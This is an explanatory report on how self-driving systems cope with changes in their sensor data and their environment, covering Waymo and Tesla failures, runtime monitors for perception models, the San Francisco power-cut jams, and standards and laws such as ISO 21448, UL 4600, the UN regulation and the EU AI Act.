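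In October 2024, the regulator NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 2.4 million Teslas equipped with "Full Self-Driving", a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras. The investigation followed four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, all of which make camera images worse. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. NHTSA set out to examine whether the software could detect poor visibility and respond appropriately.

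Glare on a camera changes the data, while fog and dust can also change the environment. The crashes are harder to interpret because Tesla requires the driver to watch the road and be ready to take over. In each crash, the software failed to avoid the collision and the driver did not intervene in time. Opening an investigation also does not establish that the software has a defect.

### Which tests would have caught these failures?

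Waymo's recall reports do not list the tests the company ran before releasing its software, so the last column of the table is inferred from the descriptions of the failures.

| Failure | Part that failed | Remedy | Test that would probably have revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded road | Planning | Narrowed where and when the cars drive, at least at first | Closed-loop approach to deep water at 40 mph or more |
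| Stopped school bus | Prediction, which misled planning | Changed the software; NHTSA is examining whether it worked | Closed-loop wait until the bus pulls in its stop arm, repeated for every software release |
| Construction zones (June) | Perception, planning or both | Changed the software and kept cars out of planned zones | Recordings of closure signs, and a closed-loop run with cones and a second hazard |
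| Hidden police officer | Probably memory of the signal | Changed the software | Closed-loop junction where traffic hides the officer for several seconds |
| Chains and gates | Perception | Changed the software | Recordings of thin barriers |

Adding mud or noise to recorded images would probably not have revealed the flood or school-bus failures. The car in San Antonio detected the water, and the cars near the buses had working sensors. Both could have scored perfectly on an open-loop perception test. An engineer studying the Tesla crashes, however, could start by adding glare, fog and dust to recordings and measuring how many pedestrians the software missed. The engineer would still need a closed-loop test to find out whether the car slowed down or alerted its driver in time.

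The length of a test matters too. At the school buses and at the police-controlled junction, the cars stopped correctly but made a mistake while they were waiting. They would have passed a test that ended as soon as they stopped. NAVSIM's four-second tests would often be too short to include the mistake.

Testers would have needed to combine closed lanes in construction zones with other hazards, because a car that avoids cones on an otherwise empty freeway may drive between them when something else looks more dangerous.

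The Waymo cases do not show that data changes are less dangerous than environment changes, because recalls involve faults that a company's tests missed. If Waymo tests dirty lenses thoroughly, it will correct most of the faults they cause before release, and the faults that lead to recalls will tend to involve something else. Its cars also combine several types of sensor, so they may lose less information than a camera-only car when one sensor is dirty or dazzled.

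### Good average crash rates and repeated failures

Waymo usually answers criticism by pointing to its overall safety record. In December 2025 it claimed that its cars had 91 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the cities where it operates, and 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. According to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025), independent analyses by the website Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that the cars are safer than human drivers. By June 2026, after more than 170 million miles, Waymo was claiming a 13-fold reduction (about 92 per cent) in crashes with serious or worse injuries, according to TNW. Rivers cites a later claim of 95 per cent.

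Waymo described the November recalls to Engadget as "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach" (*Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*).

A self-driving system can have a low average crash rate and still fail repeatedly in one situation, because that situation may account for very little of its driving.

| Serious crashes per 100 million miles | Human drivers | Automated fleet |
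|---|---|---|
| Near stopped school buses | 1 | 4 |
| Everywhere else | 99 | 4 |
| Total | 100 | 8 |

The fleet has 92 per cent fewer serious crashes overall but four times as many near school buses. Replacing the human drivers would prevent many injuries, yet children getting off a bus would be in more danger than before. (Waymo reports no collisions from the school-bus fault, so the example says nothing about its actual risk there.)

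Many of the recorded failures are not counted in the crash rate. A car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone adds miles to the record but no crash, and the same is true of the eleven closed-lane incidents in the autumn. Such failures could injure a child or a road worker who was in the way, but the crash rate will reflect that danger only after someone has been hurt.

Comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers at school buses requires knowing how many stopped buses each group met. Waymo's fleet was driving about 2 million miles a week in late 2025, according to NPR, or roughly 30 million between the start of Austin's school year and 1 December. Austin's 20 citations therefore amount to less than one per million miles driven by the whole fleet, but that rate does not show what share of stopped buses the cars passed illegally. The share would be at least 1 per cent if the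 cars had met 2,000 stopped buses in Austin, and at least 10 per cent if they had met 200. Waymo says it considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses before deciding on the recall, but its report to NHTSA gives no figures for either group.

Restricting service can also lower the average crash rate without improving the software. If Waymo keeps its cars away from roads that are likely to flood, they will have fewer accidents in water, but a car that meets an unexpected flood may be just as likely to drive into it as before. Passengers still benefit from the restriction, but the lower crash rate does not show that the cars have become more robust to floods.

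Human drivers make different mistakes at different times, but every car in a fleet can run the same faulty software. The same fault can then recur wherever the same situation arises, until the company changes the software or keeps its cars away from that situation. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes in the Bay Area. A correction can also reach every car in the fleet. Waymo told NHTSA that it began installing its construction-zone update on 16 June and had it in every driverless car by 29 June.

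## How can a running system tell that its data or its environment has changed?

A self-driving car in traffic can't check its outputs against known right answers. To detect changes, it needs *monitors*, programs that run alongside the driving software and raise an alarm. An *out-of-distribution detector* compares each input with the training data. An *operating-domain monitor* checks whether the conditions the designers listed, such as road type and weather, still hold. A car can still get into trouble without triggering either monitor.

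### Comparing an input with the training data

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built a simple detector for an aircraft that uses a camera to find the runway as it lands. The method has five steps:

1. For every training image, calculate four numbers: brightness, colour saturation, entropy (how varied the pixels are) and the amount of edges.
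2. Fit a curve to the distribution of each number.
3. Choose a threshold, such as 1 per cent, and mark the most extreme values on each curve as out of bounds.
4. In flight, calculate the same four numbers for each new image.
5. Reject the image if any of the numbers is out of bounds.

The threshold sets the balance between missed alarms and false ones. If it cuts off 1 per cent at each end of every curve, and the four numbers vary independently, the detector will reject 1 − 0.98⁴, or 7.8 per cent, of images that are just like the training images. Cutting off 0.1 per cent at each end reduces this to 0.8 per cent but lets more of the foggy images through.

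Even one false alarm per 1,000 images adds up to 36 an hour if a system processes ten images a second. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) review detection methods in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*. They consider missed alarms the more serious problem in safety-critical uses, but add that too many false alarms slow a system down and make its operators trust it less.

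Checking each number separately can miss an odd combination. Many detectors therefore use the *Mahalanobis distance*, which takes account of how the numbers vary together:

$$D(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^T\, \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)}$$

Here $z$ is the list of numbers that describes an image, $\mu$ is their average in the training data, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. Suppose brighter training images usually have more edges, with a correlation of 0.9, because sunlight casts sharp shadows. An image that is 1.5 standard deviations above average in both has a distance of about 1.5. An image that is equally bright but 1.5 standard deviations *below* average in edges, perhaps because glare has washed it out, has a distance of 6.7. A threshold of 3 would flag the second image, although neither its brightness nor its edge count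 is extreme by itself.

A tester can also set the threshold by finding where the model starts to fail. In *Evaluation of autonomous systems under data distribution shifts*, Sikar and Garcez (2024) brightened recorded images from a driving simulator by adding a fixed amount to every pixel value, on a scale of 0 to 255. The model could only just follow the correct steering angle when they added 80, and could no longer follow it when they added 120. They put the safe limit between 40 and 80, and argue that a system should stop or hand over to a human beyond such a limit.

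### Checking the listed conditions

An operating-domain monitor checks measurements against rules. In the landing experiment, Dario and colleagues required the aircraft to be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, within 4 degrees of the centre line, and tilted by no more than 10 degrees. In a real aircraft, these measurements could come from satellite navigation and motion sensors instead of the camera. Such rules are much easier to verify and certify than a neural network.

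A similar monitor in a car could look up the road type on a map, read the speed from the wheels, and get the weather from a rain sensor and a thermometer. It could check whether the map is still valid by comparing the mapped lanes with the lanes the cameras detect.

A monitor that checks operating conditions covers only those that somebody listed and that the system can measure. Dario and colleagues specified clear daylight without fog or rain, but their dataset had no weather records, so the monitor could not check the weather. When they added fog to the images, the position readings stayed the same, so the monitor could not detect the change.

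### Ordinary images, unfamiliar situations

The table compares a detector that receives only camera images with a monitor that checks listed conditions.

| Case | Out-of-distribution detector | Operating-domain monitor | Should the system act differently? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ice that looks like wet tarmac | Silent | Alarm only if it checks temperature or grip | Yes |
| New traffic rule that no sign announces | Silent | Alarm only if someone has told it about the rule | Yes |
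| Noise from a failing camera | Alarm | Silent unless it also checks the camera | Yes, if the noise hides anything important |
| Robot enters a building with black ceilings after training under white ones | Alarm | Silent | No |

Hodge and colleagues use an example from earlier research, a robot that has to avoid collisions. The colour of the ceiling is irrelevant to this task, but neural networks often become very uncertain in a building whose ceiling is an unfamiliar colour. An ideal detector would ignore features that don't matter to the task. They stress that an unusual input is not necessarily unsafe, and criticize researchers who treat the two as the same.

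The car can still detect ice from its own movements. Some of the detectors in the review learn to predict what will happen after each action, and raise an alarm when the outcome differs. If a brake command that normally slows the car by 5 metres per second every second slows it by only 1, the transition probabilities have probably changed, even though the images look normal. However, this method can detect the ice only once the car brakes.

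This method would not detect the new traffic rule, because the car moves exactly as before. Unless the system can infer the rule from how other drivers behave, it has to get the information from an outside source, such as a notice that the city sends to fleet operators.

### The domain people describe and the domain a model has learned

Even a complete list of conditions might not describe where a model works well. Ryan and McDermid, in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* (2024), argue that people define an operating domain in human terms, such as road layouts, signs and rain. Developers then use this description to collect data and plan tests. But a neural network receives arrays of numbers, and the conditions in which it works depend on patterns in those numbers. The domain it has learned may therefore have gaps that its designers would not think to test for.

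In one of Ryan and McDermid's examples, a network labelled street art on a building as a bus. A person would see an ordinary city street, well inside the domain of any urban car. Ryan and McDermid expect that more training data will close a few such gaps but won't remove the mismatch, and that relying heavily on the human description will give developers false confidence. They would rather probe the trained model to find where it fails, then decide whether each gap needs retraining or another safeguard. Their short position paper has no experiment, and they say they are unsure how feasible this approach would be.

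The landing experiment gives their argument some support. The runway detector made an error on 29 per cent of images with heavy simulated fog and on 32 per cent with the mildest level of random noise. A pilot would presumably find the fog much harder, so a list of conditions based on human difficulty would have put the limit in the wrong place.

Hodge and colleagues distinguish several reasons why a traffic-sign detector might fail. A Chinese sign is outside the domain of a car designed for Europe. A rare European sign is inside the domain, but the training data may contain too few pictures of it. Even with enough pictures, the model may not have learned the sign because the developers tuned it for the best average score. An operating-domain monitor might catch the Chinese sign by checking which country the car is in, but it would not catch either problem with the European signs. An out-of-distribution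 detector could easily miss a sign that was in the training data.

### Judging a monitor by the errors it catches

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) concludes that the usual way of scoring detectors is misguided. Researchers typically mix familiar images with unusual ones and count how many of the unusual ones a detector finds. The paper proposes counting how many of the model's errors the detector finds instead.

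There is no clear boundary between usual and unusual data. In one experiment, brightening a set of small photographs in steps lowered a model's accuracy from 94 per cent to 80, then 55, then 38. After the first step, the images already differed from the training data, but a detector that rejected them all would have discarded four correct answers for every wrong one.

They also tested what a perfect out-of-distribution detector would achieve, using two networks and 27 sets of unusual images. They simulated the detector by rejecting every image they knew came from outside the familiar set. Some sets showed things for which the model had no label, so every answer was bound to be wrong. Even with these sets, the perfect detector typically missed more than 7 per cent of the model's errors, because the model also made mistakes on familiar images. It missed more when the unusual images were blurred,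 brightened or adversarial, and it also rejected many correct answers on those images.

The choice of criterion affects which detector looks best. Guérin and colleagues compared six real detectors and got a different ranking when they counted errors caught than when they counted unusual images caught. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose thresholds, adopted their criterion.

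Dario and colleagues, who include three of the four researchers behind that argument, applied it to the runway detector. They added a third monitor, which records the network's internal values for correct detections in training, draws boxes around them, and rejects a new detection whose values fall outside every box. The table gives percentages of 2,212 ordinary test images. The last column, calculated from the others, shows what rejecting the same number of images at random would catch on average.

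| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct outputs rejected | Errors caught by random rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Operating domain | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 4.1 |
| Out-of-distribution | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 3.9 |
| Internal values | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 2.1 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 8.2 |

On ordinary images, the operating-domain monitor and the out-of-distribution detector barely did better than chance. Dario and colleagues consider the three monitors complementary because their gains nearly add up, but the gains of three random monitors would nearly add up too. They acknowledge that false alarms are still too frequent for a safety-critical system.

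On images corrupted with mild noise, the out-of-distribution detector caught every error, but only by rejecting 99.8 per cent of all images, including many the model had handled correctly. With medium frosted blur, it caught 6 percentage points of errors and missed 33, which is slightly worse than chance. The monitor of internal values missed most errors under every corruption. Dario and colleagues therefore recommend filtering out clearly abnormal images first and using the internal monitor on the rest.

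Counting errors is a better test of a monitor than counting unusual images, but testers can count only the errors in data they have collected and labelled. If a perception model correctly reports that an icy road is empty, it has made no error, so even a monitor that catches all the model's errors would give no warning. For a whole car, testers should check whether the monitor warns of unsafe actions. The operating-domain monitor also has a purpose that the table doesn't measure. It detects when the system is outside its domain, where the developers have no evidence that it is safe, even if its answers happen to be correct.

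### What should happen after an alarm?

The mildest response is to slow down. If the friction coefficient has dropped to 0.1 and the car can detect obstacles 30 metres ahead, it can stop in time from about 26 km/h, assuming a reaction time of half a second. Slowing down also gives a camera more time to get a clear view. Hodge and colleagues note that a blurred road sign may need different handling from a sign the system has never encountered. Getting closer may make the blurred sign readable, but it won't help the system recognise an unfamiliar one.

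The car can also hand over to a human. A person who has been reading needs time to look up and understand the situation. If that takes ten seconds at 100 km/h, the car travels almost 280 metres, and it has to drive that distance safely in the conditions that set off the alarm. In a driverless taxi, the only human available may be a remote assistant, who sends the car guidance over a wireless connection.

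If neither is enough, the car should reach a minimal risk condition, usually a stop. How much risk this removes depends on where the car stops and who else needs the road.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco (Fortune, 2025), and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Some Waymo cars stopped in the middle of junctions, and other drivers had to swerve around them.

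The cars had recognized the change. Waymo (2026) explains in its filing to the state regulator that they treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. Sometimes a car asks a remote assistant to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. The company reports no notable problems with dark lights in the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests began to rise far above their usual number, answers slowed, and some cars waited at junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

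The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Most crossings therefore went well, but SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

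SFCTA also writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, probably mistaking the 1,593 long stops in Waymo's filing for a count of cars. Its figure of at least 63 cars that people had to retrieve is consistent with that filing.

Requesting confirmation from remote staff is a cautious response when one car has trouble at one junction, but a power cut can make hundreds of cars send requests at once. In an invented example, the staff can answer 300 requests an hour but receive 360. After an hour, 60 cars are waiting, and the next one will wait 12 minutes. The waiting cars hold up traffic, which can lead to more requests.

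Waymo attributes the delays to the number of requests and does not mention lost connections, which may also have contributed. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage knocked out cellular networks, and a car without a connection can't get advice even when assistants are free.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that the jams show the need for a minimum standard in the definition of a minimal risk condition in SAE International's J3016, a change he has advocated for four years. Under J3016, a level 4 system has to reach a minimal risk condition without human help, while a level 3 system can rely on a person to take over. Smith argues that if a car just pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not, it is arguably level 3. He also observed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the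 jam could depend on which car moved first. Software that treats each car as independent may handle this badly.

Waymo has since set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. It can also mark an area as having a blackout, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. This involves the same trade-off as a detector's threshold, because fewer requests mean fewer blocked junctions but also fewer human checks on cars that are about to make a mistake. According to SFCTA, Waymo declined at a hearing in March 2026 to disclose how many remote operators it has relative to the size of its fleet, so outsiders can't work out how large an emergency its staff could now handle.

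### Testing the monitors

Testers need to expose the monitors to both kinds of change, and to changes that should not set them off.

| Change | How to create it | A good result |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Add mud, noise or glare to recordings at rising severity | An alarm before the model starts to miss pedestrians |
| Effects of actions | Lower the grip in a closed-loop test and keep the images the same | An alarm while the car can still stop in time |
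| Rules | Ban a turn in the simulated city, first without and then with an official notice | No illegal turn once the notice has arrived |
| Harmless change | Repaint buildings or slightly alter the camera's colours | No alarm, and no change in the driving |
| No change | Drive for many hours in ordinary conditions | Few false alarms per hour |
| One change for the whole fleet | Switch off the traffic lights across a simulated district | Short waits and clear junctions |

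Developers should set numerical requirements for the detector in advance. Hodge and colleagues recommend stating a permitted rate of false alarms at a given rate of detection, because a tester cannot check a requirement for "a robust detector".

An alarm also has to come early enough. A car travelling at 50 km/h on snow, with a friction coefficient of 0.2, needs 49 metres to stop. If it detects a blocked junction 80 metres ahead, the monitor and the rest of the software have about 2.2 seconds to react. A monitor that waits for several suspicious readings in a row will raise fewer false alarms, but it uses up part of that time. Hodge and colleagues found very few papers that report how long a detector takes to run, and even fewer that consider the slowest case.

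A test of an alarm should also test the response to it. Waymo's cars would have passed a test that ended when a car recognized a dark traffic light, or one with a single car and an available assistant. Testers would have had to simulate hundreds of cars, a limited number of assistants and a failing phone network, and then check whether an ambulance could get through.

Developers also have to repeat these tests whenever they retrain the model. Ryan and McDermid warn that an update can substantially change the domain a model has learned, even if the description of that domain stays the same. A threshold that suited the old model may then be too loose for the new one.

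## What do safety standards and laws require?

Most of the main standards and laws on automated driving cover both data changes and environment changes in some form, but none requires separate evidence about each. Most let the developer decide how to divide up the tests. Standards are voluntary unless a law or a contract makes them binding.

| Instrument | Legal force | Data changes | Environment changes | Separate evidence? |
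|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448, on hazards without a fault | Voluntary | Yes | Yes | Partly, because it separates sensing from planning and braking |
| ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles | Voluntary | Yes | Mainly as they appear in the data | No |
| UL 4600, on autonomous products | Voluntary | Yes | Yes | No |
| UN regulation on automated driving | Binding in many countries once in force | Indirectly | Yes | No |
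| Article 15 of the EU's AI Act | Binding, but not directly on cars | Yes | Some | No |
| Spanish guide to Article 15 | None | Yes | Partly | Partly |

### ISO 21448 and hazards without a fault

Carmakers have long used the standard ISO 26262 to deal with faults, such as a broken wire or a software bug. But a car can also crash on ice even when every part works as specified. ISO 21448, released in 2019 and revised in 2022, covers such hazards, which Rabe attributes to performance limitations instead of faults.

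The limitation may lie in a component or in the specification. A camera that can't pick out a pedestrian through mud has a performance insufficiency, while a planner has an insufficient specification if its designers never provided for turning back at a flood. The mud and the flood are *triggering conditions*, which expose these weaknesses.

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four areas, according to whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them.

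| | Known to the developers | Unknown to the developers |
|---|---|---|
| Not hazardous | The car stops for a pedestrian on a dry street, as tests have shown | The car copes with a fallen tree, but nobody has tried it |
| Hazardous | The car brakes too late on ice, and engineers are working on it | The car moves off when traffic hides a police officer, and nobody has thought of this |

Engineers first reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios by improving the car or narrowing its operational design domain (ODD). They also search for unknown hazardous scenarios, for example with random simulations and long drives on public roads, so that they can reduce the risk from those too. They aim to make the remaining risk from both known and unknown scenarios acceptably small, since nobody can show that there are no unknown ones left.

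Of the vehicle standards, this one comes closest to separating changes in the environment from changes in the data. It calls for verifying sensing, planning, actuation (which includes braking) and the complete vehicle. Sensing tests could reveal the effect of mud, and braking tests could reveal the effect of ice. However, the standard divides the tests by component, not by what has changed. A developer could test sensing only in real snowstorms, for instance, and be unable to tell how many of the errors came from snow on the lens and how many from the changed scene.

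### ISO/PAS 8800 and the data

ISO 21448 lacks explicit support for managing datasets, according to Rabe. ISO/PAS 8800, which ISO published in December 2024, addresses this gap for AI in road vehicles. (A PAS, or publicly available specification, can be issued faster than a full standard.) ISO/PAS 8800 treats a dataset as a safety-related product with its own life cycle. Developers set requirements for the dataset, collect, label and check the data, and keep it up to date. For a pedestrian detector, one requirement might be that the test images include some taken through dirty lenses, both by day and by night.

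ISO/PAS 8800 covers testing of the AI system, monitoring in use, and the argument that the system is safe enough. It is most useful for changes in data. Developers can add images of flooded streets to a dataset, but even a very large set of images can't show how far a car will slide on ice. To find that out, they have to combine the specification with ISO 21448 and tests of the whole vehicle.

Rabe proposes a way to check a dataset against an ODD. Developers describe the ODD as a set of scenarios, each specifying the possible movements of the car and other road users, and environmental conditions such as light of at least 500 lux. They then match recordings to the scenarios and check whether every scenario has some recordings, whether it has enough, and whether the mix is representative. This check would reveal that a dataset contained no snow, but it would count an icy street as covered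 once there were enough pictures of it. Rabe's paper is a plan for a dissertation, and he has not yet tested the method on standard driving datasets.

### UL 4600 and the safety case

The American safety organization UL published the standard UL 4600 in 2020 and has revised it since. Phil Koopman, the safety engineer who criticized Waymo's quick fixes, was its main technical contributor. Developers who follow the standard write a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use.

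UL 4600 lists common mistakes and the topics that a safety case has to address, including the ODD, sensors, machine learning, planning and actuation. It sets no fixed driving tests or pass marks. An independent assessor checks the safety case. Developers also choose indicators to track once the system is in use, so that they can detect when a claim in the safety case no longer holds. For example, if the safety case assumes that dirt rarely halves a camera's range, the fleet should record how often it does.

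Both mud and ice therefore belong in a UL 4600 safety case. But the developer may organize the case by component, hazard or scenario, so an assessor who wants to know how the car handles data changes alone may have to gather evidence from several parts of it.

### The United Nations regulation

In June 2026 the UN's vehicle-standards forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The rules apply to systems that perform the whole driving task within an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions they are designed to operate in, including systems that may ask a driver to take over. They don't cover driver assistance.

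The forum voted twice to adopt identical rules, once under each of two international agreements, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Countries in the 1958 agreement recognize one another's approvals, so a car approved in one can go on sale in the others. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition. Its rules are non-binding templates (Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026)). NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) adds that each country should start a process for adopting such rules, and give written notice of the reason if it can't. The law firm Sidley Austin expects that the United States will almost certainly not write the text into its own regulations (*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*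 (2026)).

The binding version, a draft regulation numbered 185, can enter into force in late January 2027 at the earliest. On 30 July 2026 the United Nations (2026) notified the 62 parties to the 1958 agreement that the draft would count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them, meaning at least 13, objected. The official guidance on how to interpret the regulation is due for possible adoption only in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), so some authorities may have to judge their first applications without it.

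A manufacturer has to describe its system's operational design domain (ODD), including the roads, weather, light and other road users, and support a safety case with results from simulation, test tracks and real roads. Authorities audit whether the manufacturer's scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions. The driving requirements are general, such as not causing a collision, and Sidley notes that the draft contained no quantitative ones. According to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative told the forum that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in use than on strict tests with pass marks.

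Manufacturers must supply evidence about changes in the environment. Data changes are covered less directly, through the duty to detect and respond to relevant objects. A manufacturer could test heavy snow as a single scenario and report one result. An authority can demand additional tests, including separate results for a dirty lens and a slippery road, but no duty to do so appears in the published summaries.

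The motoring federation FIA regards the rules as the start of an evolving framework, not as definitive validation of the technology (FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*). The forum's experts plan at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs. These amendments could add more specific requirements.

### Article 15 of the AI Act

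The EU's AI Act places most of its duties on systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 15 requires these systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults or inconsistencies in the system or its environment. A dark traffic light is plainly a fault in the environment. A frozen road or a lawful ban on left turns is harder to fit under the article, because neither is an error or an inconsistency. Recital 75, in the Act's explanatory preamble, also mentions unexpected situations, but a recital only helps with interpretation and creates no duty by itself.

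Article 15's cybersecurity requirements cover inputs that an attacker has designed to mislead a model. The article also requires systems that keep learning while in use to have safeguards against feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the data for later training. It does not require providers to report results separately for data changes and environment changes.

Tamponi and colleagues find the robustness duty underspecified because it sets no metrics, parameters or thresholds. According to the Act itself, benchmarks and measurement methods are still lacking. Tamponi and colleagues want providers to state both "robustness of what" and "robustness to what", since the answers depend on the use. For example, protection against attacks is crucial for a self-driving car but may not matter to an epidemiologist forecasting the spread of a virus. They propose general standards for shared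 terms and principles, specific standards for each field, and a repository where providers can suggest new tests.

Their second question, "robustness to what", identifies the gap in the Act, but their answer is narrow because it covers only changes in a system's input. They use the system's surroundings to decide which of these changes matter. A carmaker could therefore test every relevant change in the images and still not know whether the car would stop on ice.

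#### Does it apply to cars?

Article 15, like most of the AI Act, does not apply directly to cars covered by EU type-approval law, which requires an authority to approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer may sell it. However, the European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes further technical rules on AI safety components in vehicles, so Article 15 can influence a car's approval indirectly.

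The EU already has approval rules for the driving systems of fully automated vehicles, and a 2026 amendment added specifications for automated valet parking. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, publishes both texts. Inside Global Tech expects the EU to bring the UN regulation into the same framework.

The Act's main duties for high-risk AI were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them with an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The loan model that applicants learned to game would have to comply by December 2027. AI that controls a city's traffic lights would probably have to comply by then too, because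 the Act lists safety components used to manage road traffic. Article 15 does not become directly binding on the cars at the junction on either date.

### Spain's robustness guide

The standards meant to detail the requirements of Article 15 are still unfinished. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), published a non-binding guide to help providers in the meantime. It describes robustness through five properties, two of which roughly correspond to the distinction between changes in data and changes in environment. *Stability* concerns how much the output may change when the inputs vary within a given domain. *Reachability* concerns whether a system that repeatedly perceives its environment and acts on it reaches its goals and avoids failure states.

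One worked example in the guide is a test of software that detects false reports. Testers select equal numbers of true and false reports, randomly change 5 per cent of the words in each, and check whether the software still classifies them the same way. AESIA considers it especially serious if the software labels a true report false, because the report may then not be handled properly.

Random changes can alter a report's meaning. If one of the ten words is "not" or a place name, the new report may describe different events, and the old label may no longer be right. Testers would need to check what the altered reports mean before treating this as a test of data changes.

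Reachability is the better starting point for a car because it requires a closed-loop test. But tests on dry days don't show whether the car can reach its destination on ice, so a tester has to change the road grip and measure reachability again. The guide's two running examples, false reports and employee promotions, don't illustrate this because neither system has to steer or brake.

AESIA concludes from Recital 75 that a system must be able to interrupt its operation in a controlled way when nobody can adequately guarantee its robustness. This interruption also needs testing, because the cars that stopped during the San Francisco power cut got in the way of firefighters.

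### A safety case with three claims

A developer can present separate evidence on changes in a system's environment and changes in its data without waiting for a new law. Schnitzer and colleagues break robustness down into narrow true-or-false requirements and list them in a table, with the component each one concerns and the stage of development at which the evidence is due.

The table below applies this approach to the invented braking example with a slightly dirty lens and a slightly slippery road. The car travels at 54 km/h and takes half a second to react.

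| Claim | Conditions | Requirement | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data changes | Slightly dirty lens, good grip | Detect an obstacle at least 26 m away | Altered recordings, checked against real dirty lenses | Met, at exactly 26 m |
| Environment changes | Clean lens, friction $\mu$ of 0.55 | Stop for an obstacle detected 30 m away | Closed-loop runs on a wet track | Met, in 28.4 m |
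| Both together | Slightly dirty lens, friction $\mu$ of 0.55 | Stop before the obstacle | Closed-loop runs on a wet track with a dirty lens | Not met, because the car needs 28.4 m and has 26 m |

If each claim states its assumptions, an assessor can find a mismatch before anyone runs the combined test. Here, the environment claim is based on detection at 30 metres, but the data claim guarantees it only at 26 metres. A report that recorded only two passes would not show this difference.

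The combined test is still necessary because the two changes may interact in ways that separate tests miss. For instance, spray from a wet road lands on the lens, and the blurred images might make the planner brake later.

To meet the third requirement, the developer could make the car slow to 51 km/h when the lens is dirty and the road is slippery, so that it stops in 25.7 metres. The safety case would then need evidence that the car detects both conditions in time. A lower speed limit in all conditions would remove the need for this evidence but make trips slower on clear days.

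Some requirements are not numerical. For design choices, Schnitzer and colleagues suggest having a set number of independent experts review and approve the reasons. Experts could review the list of changes in the same way, with camera specialists checking the data changes and road-safety specialists checking the environment changes.

### Would more requirements make cars safer?

A carmaker might object that separate requirements for data changes and environment changes add cost and paperwork without showing that a vehicle is safe. The cost can be high. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a car fails in fewer than 1 per cent of runs, a tester needs 299 runs without a failure. Ten data changes and ten environment changes, tested singly and in pairs of one from each group, make 120 cases and would take 35,880 runs. One computer could simulate these in less than two weeks at 30 seconds each.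 On a test track, at ten minutes each, they would take about three years of eight-hour working days. A car that passed could still fail in a situation that nobody had listed, for example by driving off when traffic hides a police officer.

The worry about paperwork has a precedent in aviation. In 2006 a Nimrod patrol aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that it was full of errors. The people who prepared it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, so the work became a paperwork exercise.

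Separate robustness claims don't require developers to test every combination of changes on a track. They can test most data changes on existing recordings, use simulation to search for the worst combinations, and test only those on the track. Narrow claims are also harder to treat as a formality. A single run can disprove the claim that a car stops within 30 metres on a particular surface, whereas almost any result is compatible with the claim that it is "robust in adverse weather".

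A narrow claim can still be irrelevant to safety, so safety engineers, AI specialists and people who know the roads have to judge together whether the tests cover what matters. ISO 21448 also calls for a search for unknown hazards, which claims about listed changes cannot replace. Because the UN's rules leave so much to the manufacturer's own argument, an authority that wants separate evidence of how a car copes with mud and with ice will have to ask the manufacturer for it.
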